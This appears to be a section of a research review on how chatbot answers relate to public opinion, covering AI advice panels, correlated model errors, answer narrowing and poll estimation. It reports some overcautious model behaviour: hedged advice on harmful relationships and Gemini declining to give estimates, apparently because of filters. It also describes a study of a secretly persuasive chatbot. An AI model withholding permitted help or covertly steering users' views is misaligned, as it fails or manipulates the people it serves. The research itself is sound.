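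### Advice from several AI systems at once

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond when several AI advisers agree. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 cases from one of three prediction tasks. Depending on the task, participants judged whether someone described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether one person on a speed date would want to see the other again.

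For each case, participants gave their own prediction and said how confident they were. They then read the advice, one adviser at a time, and gave a final answer. In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, not a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the profile, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned its reasoning into a short explanation. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

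In two of the tasks, three advisers helped people more than one did. In the income task, for example, average accuracy was about 74% with three advisers and 71% with one. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further, and larger panels did not consistently make people more likely to change their answers.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table shows how often participants with five advisers switched from their own answer to the majority's.

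| Task | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Panels of three had a similar effect. On income, people switched in 84% of cases when the panel was unanimous and in 44% when it was split. Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after a split panel of three.

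Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. But when the panel was wrong, following it led many participants to abandon correct answers. In the income task with three advisers, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers agreed on the wrong one, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority.

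The effect of agreement is harder to interpret than the effect of panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned people to one, three or five advisers, but they did not assign agreement, which depended on the trees each participant happened to get. Cases on which all the trees agree probably differ from cases on which they disagree, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the cases rather than the agreement.

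Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people can read matching advice from several AIs as "expert consensus". They base this partly on the income task, where participants relied on AI advice most and where, they argue, people are more likely to see AI as knowledgeable. Participants who rated the AI as more intelligent than themselves also switched more often, though this correlation was statistically significant in only two of the six groups with more than one adviser. In written comments, one participant said that when the AI repeatedly disagreed, "the majority seemed more correct", and another described thinking in terms of a majority vote.

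These results fit the idea of perceived expert consensus, but they also fit a simpler account. People may trust advice more when several sources give it, whether or not they see those sources as experts, just as they would trust a temperature more if three thermometers showed it. The questionnaire included questions about whether the AI seemed intelligent and whether it felt pushy, but not about whether participants thought that experts, or most people, would agree with the advice.

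In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style. This did not change accuracy or how often people followed the advice, so the effect of agreement doesn't seem to require humanlike advisers.

It is unclear whether this extends to political questions. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which users treated AI as a computation or search tool and did not take agreement among several AI agents as a sign of reliability. They suggest that people respond differently when a question has a right answer. If so, four matching chatbot replies might be more likely to convince the resident that the charge cuts traffic than that it is a good idea.

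### Checking one chatbot against another

Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose decision trees that varied in their predictions. Chatbot users can't choose chatbots that way, and when people in the CNTI interviews checked an answer, they most often compared it with a second chatbot's. This check is less useful the more often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse checks on each other.

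Kohli calculated the effective number of sources for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective sources. The effective number for the human annotators was 5.8.

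All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 91% of those. Kohli calculates that they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. The correct answer was the one the majority of people had given, so the result also directly compares the models' consensus with a human one. In about 29 cases, all nine models chose an answer that most of the people had not. Those cases concerned the meaning of sentences, where we might expect models and the public to agree more than they would on politics.

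Newer models appear to share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, judge which of two AI-written replies was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. On 400 pairs of replies, the error correlation was 0.56, so the three models amounted to about 1.4 effective sources. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On 300 other pairs, about safety, the correlation was 0.60, the value used in the worked example above.

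Models that share errors can still be accurate. On the first set, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority answer was right 93% of the time. A user could reasonably trust any one of them on such a task, but checking the other two added very little. On the safety set, the models averaged 71% and their majority answer was right 68% of the time.

Results from two other fields are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The article gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent sources, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When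 models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

Hossain and colleagues got more independent judgements by mixing leading models with smaller, weaker ones. The two kinds had few errors in common, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker models' errors limited the benefit of their independence, and the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time on the first set, slightly less often than the three leading models on their own.

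All these tasks have reference answers, but most chatbot replies to policy questions are not choices between fixed options. Research on open-ended writing is closer to what users see. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. Kohli describes similar findings by researchers who call the effect an "artificial hivemind". So a resident who gets nearly the same three paragraphs about the congestion charge from several chatbots has probably learned more about what the models have in common than about how widely people share the view.

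### Persuasion and perceived consensus

Several recent experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and statements of opinion from 0 to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted ratings but reversed fewer opinions. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood what that position was.

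In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss moral scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, with a chatbot secretly instructed to push each person's judgement to be stricter or more lenient. When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, average ratings of immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot produced no change. Only 26 people were in the stricter result, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

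In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. Those who faced an opposing chatbot changed their opinions most, even though they trusted it less.

Like the British trials that compared chatbots with search engines, these studies measured participants' own beliefs rather than their beliefs about what most people or most experts think. Suppose two residents each rate their own support for the congestion charge at 40 out of 100 and guess that 50% of the city is in favour. Both read a chatbot's favourable answer. The first finds the argument about buses convincing and moves to 60, but still guesses 50%. The second stays at 40, but now guesses that 80% of the city supports the charge. A persuasion study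 would record an effect only on the first resident, although only the second has mistaken the answer for public opinion.

A change in someone's own view also doesn't show what caused it. The resident who moved to 60 might have weighed the arguments, or might have assumed that the chatbot was reporting what experts think and deferred to them. Song and colleagues' result suggests that arguments can change views substantially without such deference, since people moved most in response to a chatbot they distrusted, which would be odd if they thought it was reporting a consensus.

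Researchers could detect the second resident's change by asking participants to estimate public support before and after they read the answer, but it could still be hard to tell which belief changed first. People tend to expect others to agree with them, so a resident whom the chatbot has persuaded may then raise their estimate of public support. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a reliable poll figure along with the chatbot's answer. If those participants changed their own views just as much as the others, perceived public support would be an unlikely explanation for the change.

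## How does a chatbot's own answer differ from the spread of human opinion?

A chatbot's usual answer tends to reflect a narrower range of views than people hold, and sometimes it favors different ones. Training and sampling can make a chatbot give an answer almost every time, even if only a slight majority of the training text supports it. The wording of the question can also change which answer is most common.

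### From many opinions to one reply

Suppose the residents of a second invented city are evenly split on a congestion charge. Supporters write about it more, so 60% of the passages in the training text that take a side favour the charge. For simplicity, assume the model then has a 60% probability of answering "yes" and a 40% probability of answering "no". The uneven text has already put the model's probability of "yes" 10 points above the share of residents who support the charge.

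Post-training then changes the probabilities. In a common method, developers train a second model to give each reply a score, called a reward, that predicts which replies human raters prefer. They then adjust the chatbot's model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(reward / beta), where e is about 2.718, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

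Suppose the "yes" reply scores one point higher than the "no" reply and beta is 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, and

share of "yes" = (0.6 × 7.39) / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) ≈ 92%.

Under the usual scoring rule, a one-point gap means that about 73% of raters prefer the "yes" reply. These raters may have found it clearer without having any view on road pricing.

A beta of 0.5 is mild compared with the typical values of 0.01 to 0.1 reported by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. At 0.1, the same one-point gap would turn 60/40 into 99.997% "yes". In their example, 80% of raters prefer one of two replies, and a model trained with a beta of 0.1 gives that reply 99.9999% of the time. They trace the problem to the penalty, which controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its replies are.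 They propose controlling the two separately, and prove that one setting of their method would let the model reproduce the raters' 80/20 split.

Sampling can narrow the answer further. At a temperature of 0.25, where the power is 4, the share of "yes" in the original 60/40 split becomes

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552 ≈ 84%.

If post-training has already produced 92/8, the same setting leaves "no" with less than one chance in 10,000.

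| In the invented city | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50% | 50% |
| Model after learning from text | 60% | 40% |
| After post-training, with a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| After sampling at temperature 0.25 as well | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Close splits like this one are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined survey questions asked in many countries and found that in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support.

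The user's wording also affects the answer, because the model calculates its probabilities from everything in the conversation so far. "What would a congestion charge do for air quality?" and "Why should nurses pay to drive to work?" draw on different passages and make different replies likely. Each wording starts with its own split among possible answers, and training and sampling may make any of these splits more lopsided.

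### What comparisons with surveys found

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early large comparison between models and the US public. It gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option. It compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any model was. For most models, the distance from the public was similar to that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

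Models trained on human feedback generally matched human opinion less closely than models that had learned only from text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.80 against people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.78 against those with $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored lower against both groups, at 0.69 and 0.71, and was closer to the richer one. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answers, this model resembled the exaggerated version of liberals and moderates.

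Those models are now old, and davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than their feedback training. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Emulate or Estimate?*, testing three recent open models before and after post-training. Each model answered 59 economic questions in its own words, as if it were a survey participant. For the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, about 27% of the answers before post-training would have had to change to match the spread of human answers, compared with 43% afterwards. Raising the temperature to 1.5 did not restore the lost variety. But even before post-training, the model matched human opinion no better than an equal split across the four options, which would also have been off by 27%. The model did better on a second measure, which gives credit for near misses.

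Chatbot answers can also be less varied than people's within small groups. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) gave GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 questions on abortion and unauthorised immigration from a large 2020 survey of US citizens. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people repeat.) The models were asked to answer as members of 395 subgroups, each defined by sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, GPT-4 gave a single answer more than 95% of the probability in 80% of subgroups. In the survey, a single answer was that dominant in only 40% of subgroups. On immigration, the figures were nearly 100% and 30%. The smallest Llama model's answers on abortion were about as varied as the survey's, though the model was also less accurate.

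The survey had about 6,500 respondents, roughly 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with one member is always unanimous. The 40% therefore overstates how much real people agree, so GPT-4 probably exaggerated agreement by more than the comparison shows. Low-temperature sampling can't explain the result, because GPT-4's probabilities came from before sampling. Newer models show similar problems when they answer as imagined people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found GPT-6 Sol 31 points away from the population, no closer than the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

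Li and colleagues suggest that models give the majority answer because it is the best guess about any one person. If 60% of people favour the charge, a model that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers "yes" only 60% of the time agrees with them 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. But a model learning from text scores best by matching the true proportions, because training penalises it for giving less common continuations too little probability. The argument fits better where developers reward a model for giving each user an answer they will like.

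### Is narrowing inevitable?

The best evidence on current models comes from questions that hardly involve opinion. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to members of the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, while in an older study, 31% of US undergraduates gave it as their first answer. Across 20 comparable categories, the most common answer averaged 69% of answers among models and 36% among people. Developers have no obvious reason to favor oaks, so caution about controversial subjects can't explain why the models' answers are so concentrated.

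Uneven word frequency in writing doesn't fully explain this concentration of answers either. Parikh calculated that if models picked answers in proportion to how often the words occur in writing, the leading answer would take 12% on average. It actually took 63%. Word frequency is a rough test, since people may write "potato" often without thinking of it as the typical vegetable. In more than half of the categories, models that had only learned from text already ranked first the answer that later became the favourite.

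Parikh also followed some open models through their training. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% when the model learned to imitate sample answers, partly because it was learning to answer the question at all. Preference training then raised the share only to 58%. This suggests that preference training may not be the main cause of narrowing, even though the beta formula, which describes that stage, makes its effect look large. Preference training may matter more for longer replies, since other researchers have found that it makes summaries less varied.

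With suitable training, models can recover the missing variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. If people split 60/40 on a question, that chance is 52%. If a model's answers split 92/8, it is about 85%, which is 1.6 times as high. On survey questions, three of the four small models they tested started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. After enough further training on real people's survey answers, all four came close to the human level. The paper also shows that with too little of this training, a model's answers can be more varied than people's.

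That training teaches a model to imitate a population, which is a different aim from giving one user a helpful reply. Even a model that perfectly matched the spread of opinion in the city would show the resident a single "yes" or "no".

### When people are more decisive than models

Models don't always exaggerate what the majority says. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared models' advice with the highest-voted substantial comment on each of 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe problems with their partners and readers vote on the replies. The posts dated from October 2025 to January 2026. Four inexpensive models (DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Ministral 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) each received the text of a post, with no instruction to write like a Reddit user.

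The main measure was a "leave ratio", based on counts of wording about leaving and staying. A higher ratio means the advice leans more towards leaving, but the ratio is not the percentage of replies that recommended a breakup. Across all posts, it was 0.58 for the top comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models.

On 153 posts, many of which described controlling behaviour or infidelity, at least 70% of the qualifying comments used language about leaving. The top comments on these posts had a ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for Gemini, 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.34 for Ministral. A reader who took the models' advice as the forum's view would have badly underestimated how strongly its members agreed.

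van Nuenen argues that the models recognise harm but hold back from telling people to act on it. On 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, their leave ratio was still only 0.39, against 0.64 for the top comments. van Nuenen also points out that the gap widens as agreement in the thread rises, and reads this as caution applied regardless of how clear the case is. That part is less convincing. Selecting threads for their language about leaving is bound to raise the human figure, and the models' ratios rose too, by 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the top comments. The models seem to have followed the forum part of the way.

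The beta formula can produce this kind of result because it makes replies that raters reward more likely, even if they express the minority view. Suppose 60% of a model's likely replies say "leave" and 40% suggest talking things through, but raters give the gentler reply one point more. With a beta of 0.5, the gentler reply's share rises from 40% to 83%. This could explain the Reddit results, but van Nuenen's design can't separate the effects of post-training from those of the training text.

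The forum also doesn't represent the public well. Van Nuenen chose it because its voting rewards blunt, confident advice, and says this advice is probably more extreme than what friends or strangers would say offline. A model whose advice differs from the forum's might be closer to what most people, or most counsellors, would say. Small, cheap models may also give more timid advice than the leading ones.

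### The case that models do capture public opinion

Millions of people wrote the text that models are trained on, so a model might work as what some researchers call a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea with 35 models and 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had rated. They scored each statement by how widely people agreed about it and how well people predicted the majority's view, then calculated the same score from each model's probabilities.

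The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is respectable, given that two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at only 0.60, partly because an average of just 23 people rated each statement. But newer and more popular models weren't necessarily better. GPT-3.5 reached 0.33, and the later GPT-4o only 0.13. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, which made statements look either universally accepted or not accepted at all.

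Combining all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, about twice as much as the best single model. One half of the human sample explains the same share of the variation in the other half (0.60² = 0.36). This is the strongest result for the crowdsourcing view, but the researchers used human ratings to decide how much weight to give each model, and a chatbot user has no such ratings.

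Models did better at siding with the majority than at showing how large it was. On a score that combined agreeing with most people and predicting what most people think, the best model beat 64.5% of the human participants, though 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. A model's own answer differed from its prediction of the majority's answer only about 10% of the time. So a model's "yes" often matches the majority on everyday matters, such as whether an accountant is good at maths. Contested policies are harder, because majorities are smaller and the size of the minority matters more.

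A model may also have information about public opinion that its own answers don't show. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models directly for percentages, post-trained models generally did better than untuned ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 came close to survey results when asked about groups. Someone who wants to know what the public thinks about the congestion charge should at least ask the model that, rather than infer it from the model's own view.

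### How wording and identity change the answer

A small change of wording can turn a narrow lead into a large majority. When Parikh asked models to name a "gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond", with "sapphire" close behind. When 44 of the models were asked for a "precious stone", 88% of the answers were "diamond". Strong favourites were more stable, and "oak" kept its lead when Parikh dropped the instruction to answer in one word. But without that instruction, the leading painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. Asking for something unusual did not restore human variety, since 44% of the replies to "Name an unusual fruit" were "durian".

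A chatbot's settings also affect its answers. Many recent models can work through a question before answering, and 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with this feature switched on. Users can't always adjust the randomness of the answers. Setting the temperature to 0 had no effect on 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

On questions of opinion, the position a model takes can depend on the task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced replies when answering contested questions, but took definite sides when they had to judge between answers. A model may give a resident both sides of the congestion charge debate when asked for an overview, but pick one when asked which side has the better case.

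A balanced overview doesn't show how many people hold each view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the goal of covering the whole range of reasonable answers from the goal of giving answers in the same proportions as a population. A reply that gives each side a paragraph may cover the whole range and still create false balance. Neutral wording doesn't guarantee good coverage, either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

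Telling a model whom to imitate can change its main answer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4's main answer on abortion was that the law should always allow it as a personal choice, and this held when the description of the imagined respondent gave only sex, race and education. When the description also included religion, and the researchers combined the subgroups in their real proportions, the main answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, adding a question about religion can't change the overall result, because the survey still counts the same people.

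Telling a model to imitate a group doesn't always bring its answers closer to the group's. Van Nuenen asked the models to reply to 500 of the Reddit posts as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between the models and human commenters shrank by 38% for recommendations to leave, but grew by 77% for giving people explicit permission to act.

These experiments changed the identity the model was asked to adopt, not the information it had about the user. A chatbot with a record of a resident's complaints about parking might describe the congestion charge less favourably to that resident than to a cyclist next door. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether models were simply giving the answers users seemed to want, but their checks on some GPT models suggested otherwise. Those checks used short statements, not the long personal history a chatbot may have stored.

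The language of the question could matter for a similar reason, since people writing in Turkish and in English may have different views on road pricing. Parikh asked only in English and cautions that the typical example of a category depends on culture. Researchers could test whether the model's answer follows opinion among speakers of each language by asking the same question in both and comparing the replies with each other and with polls of each group.

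## Can a chatbot report public opinion when asked for it?

A chatbot can often give a rough idea of public opinion, and if it searches the web it may find an actual poll. Without a search, the model has to estimate the percentages from its training. In one large test on political questions, a small, older model's estimates were off by an average of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that searches can report a current, documented figure, but only if the poll is genuine. In 2026, several chatbots repeated results that a polling firm had made up.

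The resident of the first invented city asked whether a congestion charge is a good idea. Suppose the resident now asks, "What percentage of people here support the charge?" The city's poll found 56%.

### Getting percentages out of a model

Researchers have two main ways to get an opinion distribution, the share of people who would choose each answer, from a model. They can give it a multiple-choice question and read the probability it assigns to each option, as Santurkar and colleagues did, or they can ask it to write out the percentages. The resident can only do the second, because chatbots don't normally display their probabilities.

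The percentages a model writes can differ from the probabilities it assigns to each answer because the written percentages are generated text. When a model writes "B: 30%", it is producing a plausible continuation of a list. Nothing in that process ties the 30 to the probability the model would give the letter B if it had to answer the question.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models predict how typical respondents from 66 countries and regions would answer World Values Survey questions. On 37% of the questions, the option to which the model assigned the highest probability was not the one for which it wrote the highest percentage.

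The methods also got the level of agreement wrong in opposite directions. On a measure of spread that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options, real opinion averaged 0.77. The models' probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, which greatly exaggerates agreement. The written percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which slightly understates it.

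Overall, the written percentages were closer to the survey results. But they were no better at identifying the most common answer, so their advantage came almost entirely from better matching how answers were spread across the options.

| Answer on the congestion charge | Poll | Model's probabilities | Model's written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 22% | 5% | 20% |
| Somewhat support | 34% | 90% | 28% |
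| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 4% | 30% |
| Strongly oppose | 24% | 1% | 22% |

One way to score each column is to add up its gaps from the poll and halve the total, which gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the poll. For the probabilities, this is (17 + 56 + 16 + 23) / 2 = 56 points. For the written percentages, it is (2 + 6 + 10 + 2) / 2 = 10 points. The written percentages are far closer to the poll, but they put support at 48%, so the resident would wrongly conclude that most people oppose the charge. The probabilities are very lopsided, but they correctly show that most people support it.

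A guess of 25% for every answer would score 9 points, better than either. A model that lacks information can match public opinion closely by guessing evenly, and this seems to have happened with Mongolia. One model's written percentages matched opinion there more closely than in all but one other country, although Liu and colleagues say the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion was spread almost evenly across the options, so an even guess did well.

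Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture's top answer matched the model's most probable one 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the written percentages, but the distance from human opinion rose from 29 to 34 points. Mixing is reasonable for researchers who want a figure that also describes how the model behaves, but it is less accurate for the resident, who wants to know about the city. Even 29 points is a large gap, though two of the three sets consisted of questions on which groups or countries disagree most.

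### How accurate are the written percentages?

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) took 84 questions on a wide range of political issues from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write what percentage of each group would choose each answer.

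For comparison, the model answered each question 20 times as an imagined member of the group. Asking it for percentages instead gave results closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The imagined members often all gave the same answer.

Gong and colleagues placed each question's answers on a scale and compared the group's average position with the model's estimate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average error was 14.7 points, and the largest was 85. For a yes-or-no question, these are percentage points, so an average error could turn 56% support into 41%.

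The average error was larger for conservatives than for moderates, by about 6.5 points for people who called themselves very conservative and 4.6 points for those who called themselves conservative. It was only about one point larger for liberals and the very liberal than for moderates. Race and gender made almost no difference.

The evidence on topics is weaker, because Gong and colleagues inferred the effect of topic instead of calculating an average error for each one. They converted the text of each question into 100 numbers that represent its meaning, found which numbers went with smaller errors, and checked which topics scored high on those numbers. This suggests that the model did better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. The result for the war in Ukraine is unclear, because one of the numbers implies larger errors and another implies smaller ones. The resident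 can't learn from this study whether transport is an easy or hard topic for the model.

The errors were partly predictable. A statistical model that used only the question and the group explained about half of the variation in overall accuracy, and about a quarter of the variation in the average error, on questions not used to build it. A polling company could use such a model to decide when to survey real people, but chatbot users get no warning when an answer is likely to be wrong.

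GPT-4o mini is now old, and larger models may do better. As noted earlier, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 came close to survey results when asked about European populations. But GPT-4o mini's test may also have been easier than the resident's question. The survey's results were first published in March 2023 and the model's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have learned the results from summaries. Its training data may contain nothing similar about a city's opinion of a new charge.

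### Support, and how much support people expect

A chatbot may also give a user a good estimate of what people think others believe, when the user wanted to know what people believe themselves. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. It also asked how many others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they were willing, but people believed that only 43% were, an example of pluralistic ignorance.

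Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models could predict second-order beliefs. They asked four models to estimate, for each country, what share of other people residents thought would contribute to climate action. The simplest prompt gave only the country's name. Other versions added facts such as average age, income, inequality and temperature, and in some cases the share of people who were actually willing to contribute.

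The table gives each model's mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column gives the average gap between actual and perceived willingness that each model predicted when given all the information. The average gap across countries in the survey was 28.7 points.

| Model | Error with the country's name only | Error with actual willingness added | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
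| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Including the share of people who were actually willing in the prompt made Claude and Llama more accurate but GPT and Gemini less accurate. Powdthavee and Geiger found that GPT and Gemini gave this figure too much weight. These two models predicted that perceived willingness would follow actual willingness more closely than it does, so the gaps they predicted between the two were about half the real size.

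The real gap varied greatly between countries. People underestimated others' willingness by 44 points in Guinea, 42 in Afghanistan, 37 in Peru and Indonesia, 28 in Germany and Nigeria, 17 in Pakistan, 13 in France and 12 in Thailand. With full information, Claude's predicted gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.77, and Gemini's at only 0.15. All four models made larger errors for poorer countries and for those where fewer people use the internet.

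At its best, Claude was about as accurate as a simple statistical formula using the same facts (errors of 4.6 and 4.8 points in a separate comparison). But the formula needs survey data on perceptions from other countries to make a prediction, while a model can answer from a country's name alone.

It is less clear how the models arrived at their estimates. Powdthavee and Geiger argue that the best models start from actual willingness and adjust it downwards, as people do, instead of recalling published results. Withholding the figure for actual willingness from the full set of facts did increase Claude's error by 1.5 points. But replacing it with a very different false figure increased the error by only 0.8 points, which is hard to explain if Claude relied on it heavily. Three of the models had training data from after the survey's publication in February 2024, so they could have recalled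 some of the results.

Another test covered 24 questions about how much support Americans think various climate policies have. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT's 17. Gemini gave no estimates, probably because of safety filters.

About 62% of Argentines in the survey were willing to contribute, but respondents thought on average that only about 38% of others were. A model that answers "38%" has correctly predicted the perception, but a user who reads this as actual support will believe that most Argentines would refuse. If that user passes the figure on, it will reinforce people's existing tendency to underestimate how many others are willing.

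The opposite confusion matters too. If a campaign group asks a chatbot how much support Argentines think there is and gets 62%, the group will conclude that Argentines already know the level of support, and might drop a plan to tell them.

Ordinary questions can blur the difference between actual and perceived support. "Is there much support for the congestion charge?" is about actual support, while "Do people think there's much support for it?" is about perceived support. A chatbot could answer either with a single percentage, and readers couldn't tell from the number which question it had answered.

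### Are people any better at estimating public opinion?

The climate survey suggests that people can be very bad at estimating public opinion, since they underestimated others' willingness to contribute by an average of 28.7 points. Claude's error of 5 to 8 points doesn't show that the model is several times better, because people were estimating how many others would contribute, while the models were estimating what people would guess. Powdthavee and Geiger never asked the models to estimate actual willingness, and in some versions they gave the models that figure.

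In the more direct comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the best model beat most of the human participants. This suggests that a leading model may be better than most people at judging which side has a majority, at least on everyday matters. To test this properly on a policy such as the congestion charge, researchers would need to ask residents and models to estimate the same percentage, then compare both sets of estimates with a poll.

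### Finding a poll

If a recent poll exists, a chatbot that searches the web can report it instead of estimating public opinion, but it has to look for the poll. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same open-ended question about each of 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November midterm elections. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers, while GPT and Gemini hardly ever did. Miyazaki and Thompson did not ask for polls, so the results show what the models look up by default.

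Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any poll aggregator (a website that collects polls from many firms). Kalshi's prices indicate how likely a candidate is to win, not how many voters support them. A candidate expected to get 54% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning, so a reader who mistakes the price for a poll result will wrongly expect a landslide.

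Even when a chatbot does find poll figures, they may be false. In June 2026, Wedgewood Polls released a poll of a Senate primary in Louisiana, followed by a series of polls on the midterms. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the New York Times cited about 15 of them and that other national outlets used them too. On October 20, after the aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked about signs of fabrication, Wedgewood admitted to making up data. It said it was testing how easily a fake polling firm could gain attention. Some candidates said the numbers had harmed their campaigns.

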